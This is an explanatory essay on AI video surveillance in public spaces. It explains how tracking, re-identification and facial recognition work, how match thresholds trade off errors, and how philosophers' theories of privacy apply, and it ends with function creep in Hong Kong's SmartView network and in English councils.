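# AI Video Surveillance in Public Places: Its Harms, What People Expect, and the Limits Placed on It

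## What can software do with a public camera?

AI video surveillance is the use of software to interpret what cameras record in streets, stations, shops and other places open to the public. For most of the history of closed-circuit television (CCTV), cameras only stored or relayed pictures, and a person had to look at them. Video analytics, software that extracts information from camera footage, now automates much of that task. It can count the people crossing a square, pick out those wearing red coats, track where one of them goes next and, with facial recognition, identify that person. Police forces, city governments, railroads and retailers use some version of it, often on cameras they already owned. Uses range from spotting a swimmer in trouble to finding a fugitive in a crowd.

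### One pedestrian, from camera to alert

*From Lab to Field* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023) describes software connected to 16 existing security cameras at a community college, which together watch about 95,000 square feet of hallways, entrances and grounds. Suppose a woman walks in through the main entrance. A program called an object detector examines the video in batches of 30 still images, or frames, which cover about one second. In each frame, it draws a rectangle around every person and gives each rectangle a confidence score. Another program, the tracker, then links rectangles from frame to frame that plausibly belong to the same person and gives them a shared number, say 15.

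The number applies only to the first camera. When the woman turns a corner, the next camera's tracker labels her 21. To connect the two chains, the software performs re-identification. It converts the pixels inside each rectangle into a long list of numbers describing the person's appearance, and a central server compares two lists using cosine similarity. If the lists are treated as arrows a and b, their similarity is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the result is high enough, the server gives both chains one shared number. In the sample database that Yao and colleagues print, person 15 on camera 1 and person 21 on camera 2 are both number 1001. The database also lists the time, the position in the frame and a score for how unusual the movement looked, so it records the woman's route through the building but not her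 name.

Re-identification was a weak point for a long time because lighting, clutter and other people's bodies change how someone looks from one camera to the next. The model in the college system ranks the right person first in about 95 percent of searches on a standard test collection. Yao and colleagues took that figure from the model's published results rather than measuring it on the campus.

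The college system has no facial recognition. A system with it would also analyze the woman's face. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), a guide from a US standards body for forensic science, describes the steps. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, which is again a list of numbers. It then compares her template with the template of every face on a watchlist, the set of people the system is looking for. If a similarity score exceeds the match threshold, the operator receives an alert showing the two faces side by side and decides what to do. If no score exceeds it, the guide calls for her image and template to be deleted immediately, although the underlying video may remain.

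Recognizing faces requires more from a camera than counting or tracking people. According to an OSAC guide, current face recognition software works best with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Adult eyes are about 64 millimeters apart, so a common two-megapixel camera, with an image 1,920 pixels wide, can put 80 pixels between them only when its view is about 1.5 meters wide or less. The guide also recommends mounting cameras roughly 1.8 to 2.4 meters up, much lower than most older ones. With a camera high on a pole overlooking a whole plaza, software may therefore count and track people well but recognize their faces poorly.

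### The match threshold

Whoever runs a face recognition system chooses the similarity score at which it reports a match. Setting a higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance that two faces belong to the same person.

In an invented example, eight people walk past a camera. Three are on the watchlist, and they score 0.81, 0.61 and 0.57 against their own photographs. The other five are not on it, but the software still finds the entry each most resembles, with scores of 0.63, 0.58, 0.49, 0.41 and 0.33.

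| Match threshold | Correct alerts | Missed matches | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold sorts all eight correctly, because the stranger who scored 0.63 against somebody on the list scored higher than two of the wanted people did against their own pictures. Better software and sharper photographs move the two groups of scores further apart, while the threshold only sets the score that counts as a match.

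Testers describe the outcome with two rates, which Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* defines. The true positive identification rate is the share of watchlisted people in the video whom the software correctly identifies. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly matches to someone on it. In the example, a threshold of 0.60 gives a true positive rate of two out of three and a false positive rate of one out of five.

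Small changes to the threshold matter in real systems too. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software from the Japanese company NEC that two British police forces were using. Computer Weekly reported that at the default threshold of 0.6, the software would falsely match one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 against a smaller list. A longer list makes an accidental resemblance more likely because the software compares each passer-by with every entry. According to ID Tech Wire, the testers saw one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. These numbers do not apply to other products. The laboratory's later test of software from another company, Corsight, used thresholds of 50, 55 and 63 on a different scale.

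### Four outputs, live or afterwards

Systems that look alike from the street can produce very different information. Counting gives a quantity, such as 212 people in a square at noon. Classifying assigns a person or object to a category, such as "cyclist," "child," "wearing a red coat" or "running." Tracking joins separate sightings into a path, with or without a name. Identifying links the path or picture to a particular person through a face, a license plate or something else.

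Counting, tracking and identifying people are less distinct than the labels suggest. A system that counts visitors has to track them at least briefly, or it will count the same person in every frame, so the only difference between a counter and a tracker may be what data the operator keeps. An anonymous path also becomes an identified one once any point on it is linked to a name, for example through a card payment at a till in view of a camera.

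Software can analyse video live or after it has been recorded. Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes with a watchlist to prompt an immediate response, so it scans many people who are of no interest to the police in the hope of finding a few who are. Retrospective facial recognition takes one face from recorded footage or a photograph and searches for it in a database. It can begin with a single suspect, but it can also search footage from days when nobody suspected that person of anything. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) also tested operator-initiated recognition, in which an officer submits a picture of someone, typically a person standing in front of them. Britain's Home Office has commissioned tests of software for a new national facial matching service, which is to handle retrospective and operator-initiated searches. Other video analytics can also be used live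 or retrospectively, since almost anything that can trigger a live alarm can serve as a search term in an archive.

### Behavior, plates, clothes and sentences

Behavior detection flags actions or situations, sometimes using rules that an operator sets in advance. Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found vendors already selling alarms for people who cross a line drawn on the picture, linger too long, start running, leave an object behind or lie motionless on the floor. Other systems instead learn from long stretches of ordinary footage and flag whatever departs too far from it. The college system works this way. It reduces each person to a moving skeleton of joints, scores the movement, and sends an alert to a phone if the score stays above a threshold for three batches of frames in a row. The alert arrived 26.76 seconds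 later on average. On a standard test, the model scores an abnormal movement above a normal one about 85 percent of the time, but abnormal there means only rare in the training footage, which could include a person dancing in a hallway. Systems also commonly monitor dense crowds, and CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists this among that network's new functions.

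License-plate readers record passing vehicles and make the records searchable by plate and often by the vehicle's appearance. Reason's *San Jose's Creepy and Deeply Intrusive ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes figures from a lawsuit whose plaintiffs want the court to find the system in San Jose, California, unconstitutional. According to the plaintiffs, the readers captured some 360 million images in 2024, and about 0.25 percent of them, or around 900,000, matched a police "hotlist" of stolen vehicles, suspects, missing persons and the like. The other 359 million or so showed vehicles that the police had not listed.

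To make footage searchable by clothing or other attributes, the software classifies each person in it and assigns labels that the operator can filter. Years before 2025, New York's police could reportedly search their cameras for someone in a red baseball cap. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) reports that an operator could by then ask for a man in a purple shirt with a violin case and search vast amounts of footage for him.

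Plain-language search lets users look for things that aren't on a fixed list of labels. Older software learned each category from many labeled pictures and could find nothing else. Vision-language models learn from images and text together, so they can draw on general knowledge. In Stanley's example, such a model might find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026) describes intelligence officers searching video for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a recently repainted vehicle. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. Civilian firms also sell this capability. Calcalist reports that Conntour, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2024, lets customers search camera networks for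 objects, individuals or behaviors in ordinary language. The answers can be wrong, and when the trade analysts IPVM tried an early product of this kind, they found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad".

### When software replaces the operator

In an early and influential 2019 report on why this matters, Stanley argued that gathering video had become cheap but watching it remained expensive, so most footage went unseen. People in public were visible but "practically obscure", a phrase he took from a US Supreme Court decision. Human attention also limited monitoring. Justice Department experts he quotes found that most people's attention to a monitor falls below an acceptable level after 20 minutes.

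Monitoring video has since become much cheaper. In 2025 Stanley estimated that a general-purpose AI model could analyze video for roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, monitoring one camera around the clock would cost about $876 a year. Paying guards $20 an hour to do the same would cost about $175,000, or 200 times as much. One guard can watch several screens, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

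Software also changes how long records last and how easily they can be searched. An operator who sees a woman cross a square has usually forgotten her by evening, whereas a database keeps the record until somebody deletes it. Retracing a person's week by hand would take a detective days of viewing, so detectives did it mainly for serious crimes. With an index, it takes a query, and people run queries freely. According to the San Jose plaintiffs, government employees across California searched that city's license plate database nearly 2.5 million times in the second half of 2025. Stanley also predicted that search would extend to old footage from cameras that had no analytics when they recorded it. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) distinguishes mass surveillance, which computers and networks made possible, from mass spying, which AI makes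 possible because it can answer questions about what the footage contains.

Much of Stanley's forecast has come true. He expected analysis to become as cheap as collection, and he reported in 2025 that most commercial surveillance cameras had some analytics built in. He imagined police typing detailed descriptions of strangers into a search box, and a product now lets them do this. He warned of alerts based on people's patterns of movement, and in July 2025 the ACLU reported that Flock, a US maker of license-plate readers, was using AI to flag "suspicious" patterns to police. Drone surveillance has developed more slowly. Stanley discussed aircraft that would follow everyone in a city at once, but in September 2025 he wrote that autonomous drone patrols were only starting to appear.

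He predicted that companies would sell software to read emotions and that it would not work, since a review of more than a thousand papers had found no reliable way to infer feelings from facial movements. Newer models readily guess a stranger's mood and even social class, but their fluency does not make facial movements a more reliable sign of feelings. His largest claim, that everyone's public behavior would come under constant automated judgment, remains a forecast. In 2025 he still described society as moving toward it.

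### How widespread the systems are in 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of surveillance cameras. Estimates rest mostly on shipments or on what a few authorities disclose, according to Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), and a count of cameras does not show how many have analytics switched on. Their paper, *Surveilling Surveillance*, cites figures of 350 million cameras worldwide in 2016 and about 50 million in the United States, which are now old. Figures for individual networks give a better idea of the present scale. Moscow has almost 300,000 surveillance cameras, according to Nasha Niva's *After the assassination of Ayatollah Khamenei* (2026). AI-linked cameras, many of them from Flock, have appeared in thousands of US cities, according to Live Science's *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities*. Hong Kong has installed more than 5,000 cameras since 2024, according to Noovo Info's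 *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026). It switched on facial recognition across its network on November 16, 2026, and its police aim to have 60,000 cameras by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026).

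## Can people lose privacy where anyone may look at them?

Most of what street cameras record is visible to anyone standing nearby. Their defenders therefore argue that a woman who walks across a public square has already shown herself to everyone in it, so a camera that films her takes nothing she was keeping private. The idea is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophical discussions of privacy start from Aristotle's account of the household, which he set apart from the public realm. If privacy belongs to the household, "privacy in public" sounds like a contradiction.

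### The plain-view objection

Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, set out to defeat the argument that people have no privacy to lose in public, but first she presented it in its strongest form. Suppose a man walks downtown in a red sweater. The sweater's color is not sensitive, so even a weak competing interest outweighs any wish to keep it private. He has also revealed the color himself and cannot reasonably expect to make it private again. Stopping other people from noticing the sweater, remembering it or mentioning it to a friend would also greatly restrict their freedom. Nissenbaum called this the "knock-down" argument because philosophers, judges and companies had found it so compelling. Even Jeffrey Reiman, a philosopher who thinks people need privacy to form a sense of self, had conceded in 1976 that the right to privacy includes no right "never to be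 seen even on a crowded street".

Companies used the argument too. In 1990 the software maker Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with the names, addresses, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. Some of the data was inferred. Executives said the data came from the public domain and included nothing intimate. They canceled the product after about 30,000 letters of protest, but they never accepted that it would have violated anyone's privacy.

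Nissenbaum answers that the argument confuses agreeing to expose something to view with agreeing to give up control over it. A shopper accepts that other customers will see the pregnancy test in her basket, but she has not agreed that the store may record the purchase and sell the record to a firm that will combine it with other records. Patent and copyright law already rest on this difference. An author can sell a book to anyone who wants it and still control who copies it.

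The comparison with copyright shows that a law can let people look while restricting what they do with what they see. It does not show that the shopper deserves such a law, because copyright protects works rather than facts, and the time someone crossed a square is a fact. Nissenbaum borrowed only the legal mechanism and declined to endorse the view that people own their personal information.

The plain-view objection defeats any claim to a right not to be seen in public, and its point about other people's freedom also holds. Protesters and reporters film in public, as the police do. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*, a US law review piece on the protests of 2020, cites experts who think live video from the crowd helps protect demonstrators against police violence. A general ban on recording strangers would stop that filming too. Anyone who defends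 privacy in public therefore needs a way to distinguish acceptable recordings from unacceptable ones.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. People tell doctors about their bodies and loan officers about their debts without feeling exposed. Although a name is much less intimate than a diagnosis, the same people may resent a store clerk who asks for their name and address when they pay cash, because the question does not belong in that setting.

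The 1998 paper gave only an outline. In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum described each flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person it is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, for sale or under a court order). A change in any of these can break a norm.

Suppose a railroad uses a camera above a platform to count passengers. Later the police ask the railroad to search the camera's pictures for a woman named Ana Ruiz.

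| Parameter | Counting passengers | Searching for Ana Ruiz |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The crowd as a whole | Ruiz, and everyone whose face the software compares with hers |
| Sender | The railroad | The railroad |
| Recipient | Station planners | The police |
| Information type | Number of people on the platform | Who she is, where she was and when |
| Transmission principle | Automatic totals, for managing crowds | At police request, without her knowledge |

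Only the sender stays the same. A passenger looking up at the camera would notice no difference, since its position and view have not changed. The plain-view objection depends only on what the camera can see, so it applies equally to both uses. Contextual integrity can distinguish them, and it can also distinguish two searches that use identical software. If station staff look for a lost six-year-old because his parents have asked them to, the type of information is the same as in the police search, but the recipient and the terms are different.

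Sometimes the loss of privacy depends mostly on who receives the footage. In Portland, Oregon, police policy let officers send live video of demonstrations to the bureau's own facilities. In July 2020 the bureau also streamed protests to the public, with links from a Twitter account that had nearly 250,000 followers, and zoomed in on individual faces and shoes. Anyone on the street could have seen those faces, but the stream also made them available to employers and extremist militias. *First Amendment Limitations* describes how the threat of retaliation by both deters people from protesting. The ACLU sued under a state law against surveillance of political activity, and within days a court barred the city from recording protesters who were not engaged in crime.

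The theory is less helpful when people dispute the norm itself. A station is a place for travel, shopping and police work. Passengers expect guards to watch for thieves, but it is unclear whether that expectation covers software that checks every face. Nissenbaum acknowledged in 1998 that she had no ready theory of contexts. She also saw that norms must protect something of value, because otherwise a critic could reply that people will get used to new ones. One such value is the ability to keep relationships separate. She quotes the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman on a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but private about her sexuality with family and coworkers in Sacramento. Although she has marched in public, she could lose that separation if someone showed pictures of the march to people in Sacramento.

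Nissenbaum later added another step, asking whether a new flow of information serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Hard cases depend mostly on this step, an ordinary moral question on which reasonable people disagree. Contextual integrity is therefore more useful for identifying what has changed about a camera than for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

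### Many harmless sightings

In a detective novel that Nissenbaum quotes, a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park at the time of the killing. He says hundreds of people saw him, but he has no real alibi because none of them could identify him. Until recently, people in public relied on this kind of anonymity without thinking about it.

Nissenbaum also imagines a man going about his day on April 4, 1997. One stranger sees that he is tall and blond and wears chinos. Another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each stranger learns little about him, but anyone who had all four observations would know a good deal about his family, habits and politics.

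Reiman (1995), in *Driving to the Panopticon*, made this aggregation argument about highway systems that would record where each car went. He wrote that privacy depends on locked doors and closed curtains, but also on how people's public activities are scattered over space and time. Tracking systems gather records of those activities and make a life "visible from a single point". He took the image from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a circular prison in which a guard at the center could see every cell. The combined record can also be used to guess things that no camera filmed, such as who a driver's friends are or whether she is faithful to her husband.

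An invented example shows how quickly harmless facts single somebody out. In a city of 200,000 people, suppose that 1 in 100 uses the main station at 7:40 each morning, 1 in 50 goes to a certain swimming pool on Tuesdays, and 1 in 40 parks near a certain church on Sundays. Each fact is true of thousands of people: 2,000, 4,000 and 5,000. If the habits are unrelated, the number of people with all three is

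200,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 1.

Real habits overlap, so the true figure would differ, but it shrinks with each added fact. Someone can therefore use a path with no name attached to single out one person before any software reads a face or a license plate.

Reiman also concludes that new surveillance systems should be judged together with existing ones. A single system may look harmless because people can avoid it by doing things elsewhere, but each addition leaves them fewer places to do so. A city that assesses its bus cameras, license-plate readers and shop cameras separately, and approves each as a small loss of privacy, will underestimate the total loss.

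Lawmakers can limit how long police may watch someone in public even though, as a skeptic might object, there is no particular sighting at which the harm begins. They set speed limits even though there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous. The law professor Christopher Slobogin has proposed letting police watch a particular person in public for up to 20 minutes in total at their own discretion, requiring reasonable suspicion beyond that, and probable cause, a stricter standard, after 48 hours.

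The harm of a single sighting is harder to explain with the aggregation argument. A camera can recognize a man entering an addiction clinic without combining sightings over time, and he may mind that more than a month of records showing him on his way to work. Aggregation is a strong reason to limit how long operators keep footage and how widely they link it, but a much weaker objection to a single live scan.

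### Obscurity

Police could follow a suspect around a city and gather scattered facts in a notebook long before they had software, but software reduced the effort required. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, based an account of privacy on that observation. They call information obscure when it is hard to find or understand. Obscurity gives some protection because most people will not make the necessary effort unless they think the result is worth it. It makes discovery less likely, but a determined stalker may still find the information.

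Their account draws on earlier work about online information, in which information counts as obscure if a search won't find it, others can't get access to it, it doesn't identify anyone, or a reader can't make sense of it. The same test suits camera footage. Footage on a shop's own recorder, with no index and no names, may be obscure in the first three ways. A link to a city network provides access, an index makes the footage searchable, and facial recognition attaches names. Vision-language models can help viewers make sense of the footage by describing what people in it are doing.

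The US Supreme Court recognized an interest of this kind in 1989. Journalists wanted the FBI's compiled record of a person's arrests and convictions. Much of the information in such records was already available in courthouse files around the country, but the Court held that freedom-of-information law did not require the government to release the compilation. Hartzog and Selinger (2019) argue in *Why You Can No Longer Get Lost in the Crowd* that lawmakers still neglect this middle ground, the everyday actions that people share with some others but not with everyone.

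Reiman separated formal protections of privacy, such as rules and manners, from material ones, such as walls and distance, and thought the material ones more reliable. In Thomas Hobbes's England, it took about a week to travel from the west coast to the east. Reiman suggested that a king with no legal limits on his power could probably intrude less on his subjects' lives then than a US president can now, despite the Constitution's limits. If he is right, a rule against searching footage replaces only part of the protection that the difficulty of searching used to give.

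Obscurity explains the case of the man at the clinic, which aggregation could not. It also explains why an unwatched camera differs from one with a search engine, even when both record the same pictures. But Hartzog and Selinger call the concept fundamentally descriptive, so showing that software has reduced obscurity does not show that a particular reduction was wrong. Each case needs its own argument, since obscurity once hid the lost child in the station as well as the woman avoiding a violent ex-husband. People also have no obvious right to the inefficiency of older technology. The best reply is that societies often add difficulty on purpose, as when they require police to obtain a warrant. Where cheap software has removed a useful accidental obstacle, legislators can replace it with a deliberate one and choose whom it should slow down.

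### When no human looks

Suppose a live facial recognition camera scans a woman's face, finds no match on its watchlist, and deletes her image and template within a second, without any person seeing the picture. On some accounts, she has lost no privacy.

In a 2005 newspaper essay on electronic surveillance, Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, argued that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being (quoted on the blog TeachPrivacy). He added that the computer's first sift keeps most private data from being read by any person. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *Warshak v. United States*, stating that a computer scanning millions of e-mails for pornography or viruses does not invade anyone's privacy in their content. The full court later vacated that opinion on other grounds. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009)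 quotes the statement and asks whether a computer's handling of data should count so differently from a person's.

Posner has a point about sifting, since a filter that discards thousands of faces unseen exposes fewer people than a guard who studies each one. His reason, that software isn't sentient, is weaker. Replying to this line of thought, the ACLU argued that people fear the consequences of being watched, and that sentience seemed important only because machines had never been able to act on what they picked up. If a shop door stays locked whenever its camera recognizes a banned customer, the software has identified her and turned her away without a human reading anything. Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, also challenges what he calls the received view, that robots and AI don't matter to privacy law because they lack sentience and human-level cognition.

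However, influencing people's behavior does not by itself prove that they have lost privacy. The ACLU of Texas discusses roadside signs that display each driver's speed. These signs make drivers slow down, but they identify nobody and keep no record, so nobody learns anything about the drivers.

The philosopher Kevin Macnish offers a more careful version of Posner's conclusion. He holds that people lose privacy only when someone gains access to information about them. In his example, he leaves his diary in a coffee shop and comes back to find it on a stranger's table. If she has not opened it, he has lost control of the diary for a while but has lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, the scanned woman keeps her privacy unless the software raises an alert and an operator looks at her face. Macnish thinks collecting data that no one looks at may still be wrong because it frightens people or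 creates a danger, but he does not want to call those wrongs losses of privacy.

On control accounts, however, the woman did lose privacy, but only very briefly. The legal scholar Charles Fried defined privacy as control over information about oneself, and she had no say over whether the software measured her face. Reiman thinks this definition is mistaken because nobody may use the toilet in public, so people have no real choice about who sees them do it, yet a spy in the bathroom plainly violates their privacy. Control accounts also imply that people lose privacy nearly everywhere, since a pedestrian cannot control whether the next stranger has a good memory for faces.

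Reiman defines privacy as a condition in which others lack access to a person. He explains that in both the bedroom and the bathroom, people want others not to have access "at their discretion". This shifts the emphasis from what the operator saw to what the operator could choose to see. He describes stored records as a material condition for invading privacy, and therefore as a kind of power that tempts its holders however good the rules are. The table applies the four views to the woman at the camera.

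| Account | Scanned and deleted, unseen | Stored but never opened | Alert shown to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine processing is harmless (Posner) | No loss | No loss | Possible loss |
| Actual access (Macnish) | No loss | No loss, but a risk | Loss |
| Control (Fried) | Brief loss | Continuing loss | Loss |
| Vulnerability to power (Reiman) | Depends on who controls the watchlist and the deletion | The operator can look at will | The operator has used the power |

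Macnish describes what happened to this woman in that second most accurately, because nobody found out anything about her. His account is less useful for judging the whole system. By his account, a city could scan a million faces a day with almost no loss of privacy, even though its police could add anyone's face to the watchlist the next morning. That power over the list is troubling, and it hardly matters for a legislator whether philosophers call it a loss of privacy or a threat to privacy.

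Deletion reduces that power only if the operator cannot easily undo it. If the video is kept, as the OSAC guide allows, anyone who has it can make a new template from it later. "Deleted within a second" then applies only to the template, because the video still shows the woman's face.

### Mrs Aremac at her window

In 2007, the philosopher Jesper Ryberg illustrated the plain-view objection with Mrs Aremac, whose name is "camera" spelled backwards. She is an old lady who can no longer walk outside and spends each day watching the street from her third-floor window. She clearly violates nobody's privacy. Ryberg asks why a CCTV camera on the same floor should be any worse, and argues that any morally relevant difference would have to lie in how she and the camera operate.

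He then considers possible differences between her and a camera. Cameras can zoom and follow people, but so can her eyes. People on the street may not know that a camera is watching, but they may not notice her either. Perhaps a camera treats everyone as a potential criminal, but a police officer on patrol also watches the street to prevent crime, and few people think the officer violates their rights. Ryberg accepts that people have legitimate privacy interests in public and that CCTV may be objectionable on other grounds. He concludes only that it does not violate a right to privacy.

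Benjamin Goold, a legal scholar, replied that Ryberg had picked the most harmless observer available. If Mrs Aremac were instead a man who gets sexual pleasure from spying on his neighbors, people might well feel that he had invaded their privacy, although he would see exactly what she sees. So it matters who is watching. Goold mainly argues that the state is a different kind of watcher from a private individual, and that a right to privacy from surveillance is chiefly a right against the state. The voyeur example supports these claims about the state less well than it supports the point that the observer's identity matters, because the voyeur is a private individual too. Goold allows that companies complicate his view, since a shop can use its cameras to exclude someone or pass information about her to others.

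Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, explains more fully why the watcher's identity matters. Mrs Aremac watches the street because she has no other way left to take part in its life. A government camera is there to police that life, and what it records can affect people's liberty and standing. A government therefore needs a justification and authorization that an old lady does not. Lever compares authorization to an invitation. Whether reading a diary invades its owner's privacy depends on whether the owner has allowed it, even though the words are the same. This answers Ryberg's claim that only the manner of watching can count. A critic might still say that an unauthorized camera breaks the rules for governments without invading anyone's privacy, but Lever responds that one act can do both.

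Lever is more tentative about the charge that using cameras means treating everyone as a suspect. She thinks such an attitude would be degrading, but she is unsure that using CCTV has to express it.

Lever also denies that Mrs Aremac and a camera watch in the same way. Mrs Aremac's attention comes and goes, whereas a camera "does not day-dream". This was only half true in 2007, when the camera recorded everything but the attention of the guard at the monitor wandered much as hers did. Video analytics has since made Lever's description accurate. To match a modern network, Mrs Aremac would have to compare every passer-by with thousands of photographs, forget nothing, and pool her notes with a watcher at every other window in the city. Nissenbaum quotes the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who in 1985 imagined almost exactly this, with neighbors writing down all they see from their windows and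 combining their notes into detailed profiles of everyone who passes. Ryberg's comparison still holds for a single camera that relays a picture to one bored guard and keeps no recording, but not for cameras that share an index.

Unequal power also affects how serious a breach is. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum argued that violations of norms call for a political response when they are widespread and systematic and the parties differ radically in power and wealth. Even so, Lever does not conclude that government cameras violate people's rights. She and Ryberg both assume, for the sake of argument, that CCTV helps to reduce crime. In her view, whether a camera then violates a right to privacy depends on whether it is needed to prevent more serious harms to interests of comparable importance, such as life, and whether the government could make it less intrusive without losing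 its benefits.

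## How do cameras installed for one purpose come to serve others?

Lever's test is whether a government camera prevents a serious enough harm with a small enough loss of privacy. The answer depends on the camera's purpose, which can change after the camera is installed. Function creep is the use of a system beyond its original purpose. Some of it is welcome, as when a camera installed to catch burglars is used to find a missing man with dementia. Other new uses amount to monitoring that the public never approved and might have refused.

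Suppose a city buys cameras to count pedestrians. The cameras may come with face matching that the city does not use but that a technician can switch on later. The city can also give the police, or another city's police, access to the recordings without changing the cameras. The council can add to the list of permitted purposes, perhaps extending it from robbery to theft and then to littering. An employee with a password can look up an ex-wife without any change in equipment or rules. Councils usually have to vote on a longer list of purposes, or at least publish it. But a software setting, a login or a private search may leave no public trace, so outsiders may learn of it years later or never.

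### A feature waiting to be switched on

In 2019 Hong Kong's government began installing "smart" lampposts to collect data on weather, air quality and traffic, with about 400 planned for four busy districts. Officials promised in *Smart lamppost functions explained* (2019) that the posts had no facial recognition and that no third party would receive their pictures for facial recognition. Residents still worried about privacy. An advisory committee then agreed unanimously to replace the cameras with laser and heat sensors, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Multi-functional Smart Lampposts Technical Advisory Ad Hoc Committee holds fifth meeting*.

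Smart lampposts in Hong Kong now carry police cameras. These are part of SmartView, a network begun in 2024 that also has cameras on ordinary lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView*. SmartView is a separate program that uses its own cameras, not the old ones from the lamppost scheme. The 2019 promise covered only that scheme, so it did not bind whoever ran the next one.

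Officials were open about their plan to add facial recognition to SmartView. In July 2024, when a trial in the Mong Kok district had only 15 cameras, the security minister, Chris Tang, said the police would do so and called it "a natural trend", as Ma (2024) reported in *Hong Kong police surveillance cameras in public places will have facial recognition*. A year later the police said they could activate facial recognition once their "backend" was ready, according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). Meanwhile, other government departments' cameras were added to the network. At the end of 2025 it had about 11,000 cameras, 5,000 installed by the police and 6,000 by other departments, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). That probably explains why some reports in late 2026 gave the network 5,000 cameras and others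 more than 10,000.

Facial recognition went live on Hong Kong's CCTV network on November 16, 2026. The police told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that only a few trained officers can use it, that they need a supervisor's approval each time, and that the force logs and reviews every operation. The approving officer must be an inspector or above, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). Officers assess whatever the software flags and use other investigative methods before they act. The force keeps footage for up to 31 days and facial recognition data for up to 180 days (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

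The 180-day limit on data weakens the shorter limit on footage. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local reporting by the anoni.net community, cites an account in which police can use the data to establish when and where a camera caught someone they had searched for, even after deleting the footage. The record of that person's movements can therefore last six months rather than one. The police argue that the data takes up little storage and that they sometimes investigate crimes six months or a year old. They also say they will not run facial recognition on every camera, because their computing power is limited. But a larger budget could remove that constraint.

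The police credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases and arrest 2,831 people by October 31, 2026. They activated facial recognition across the network two weeks later, so those totals mostly reflect what the cameras did without it. The best evidence for the new function is a single search during an October trial, when the police found a missing person in their eighties within 90 minutes of the report.

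Critics object mainly to who enforces the rules. Eric Lai, a fellow at Georgetown's center for Asian law, said in October 2025 that no independent watchdog effectively oversees Hong Kong's police and that the city has no clear rules on their use of AI, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). The inspector who approves a search works for the same force as the officer who requests it. The permitted purposes are also broad. The police list national security first, ahead of crime, and include crowd management at public events. Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020, a year after huge pro-democracy protests, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026). The police could use the cameras to watch protest organizers without adding a new purpose to the list.

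Shopping malls are next, with the first four expected to join by the end of 2026. Officers have had to go to a mall and fill out paperwork to get its footage. Once the mall is connected, they will be able to watch the footage from the office. This removes the kind of obstacle Hartzog and Selinger describe, which protected shoppers only because it made getting footage inconvenient. Tang has said the public might not need separate notice, and mall owners decide whether to post any. The city's privacy commissioner advised in 2025 that people do not normally expect cameras in public to identify and track them, so operators need a strong justification. The police say the commissioner saw no legal problem with connecting the malls, but as of November 8, anoni.net had found no public statement from the commissioner's office.

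Two councils in northern England switched on facial recognition with much less publicity. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found it enabled on 130 cameras in Preston and 193 in North Tyneside. Makers build face matching into such cameras along with other functions, such as detecting weapons or trespassers, and the buyer chooses which to use. Some councils own such cameras but have left face matching off. Neither Preston nor North Tyneside consulted the public before using it.

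North Tyneside runs watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. The council announced the cameras as a way to investigate antisocial behavior and other offenses, and many of them are in housing blocks. One of its documents mentions searching for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity". Preston says it has a watchlist on only one camera, for people banned from the town hall. That camera is in an office where residents get help with welfare benefits. By the council's account, its other cameras have the function enabled but no watchlist, and it could add one without buying any equipment. Lancashire Police can already watch the live feeds during an investigation.

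Three more councils told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. Residents could not have told which answer was right by looking at the cameras.

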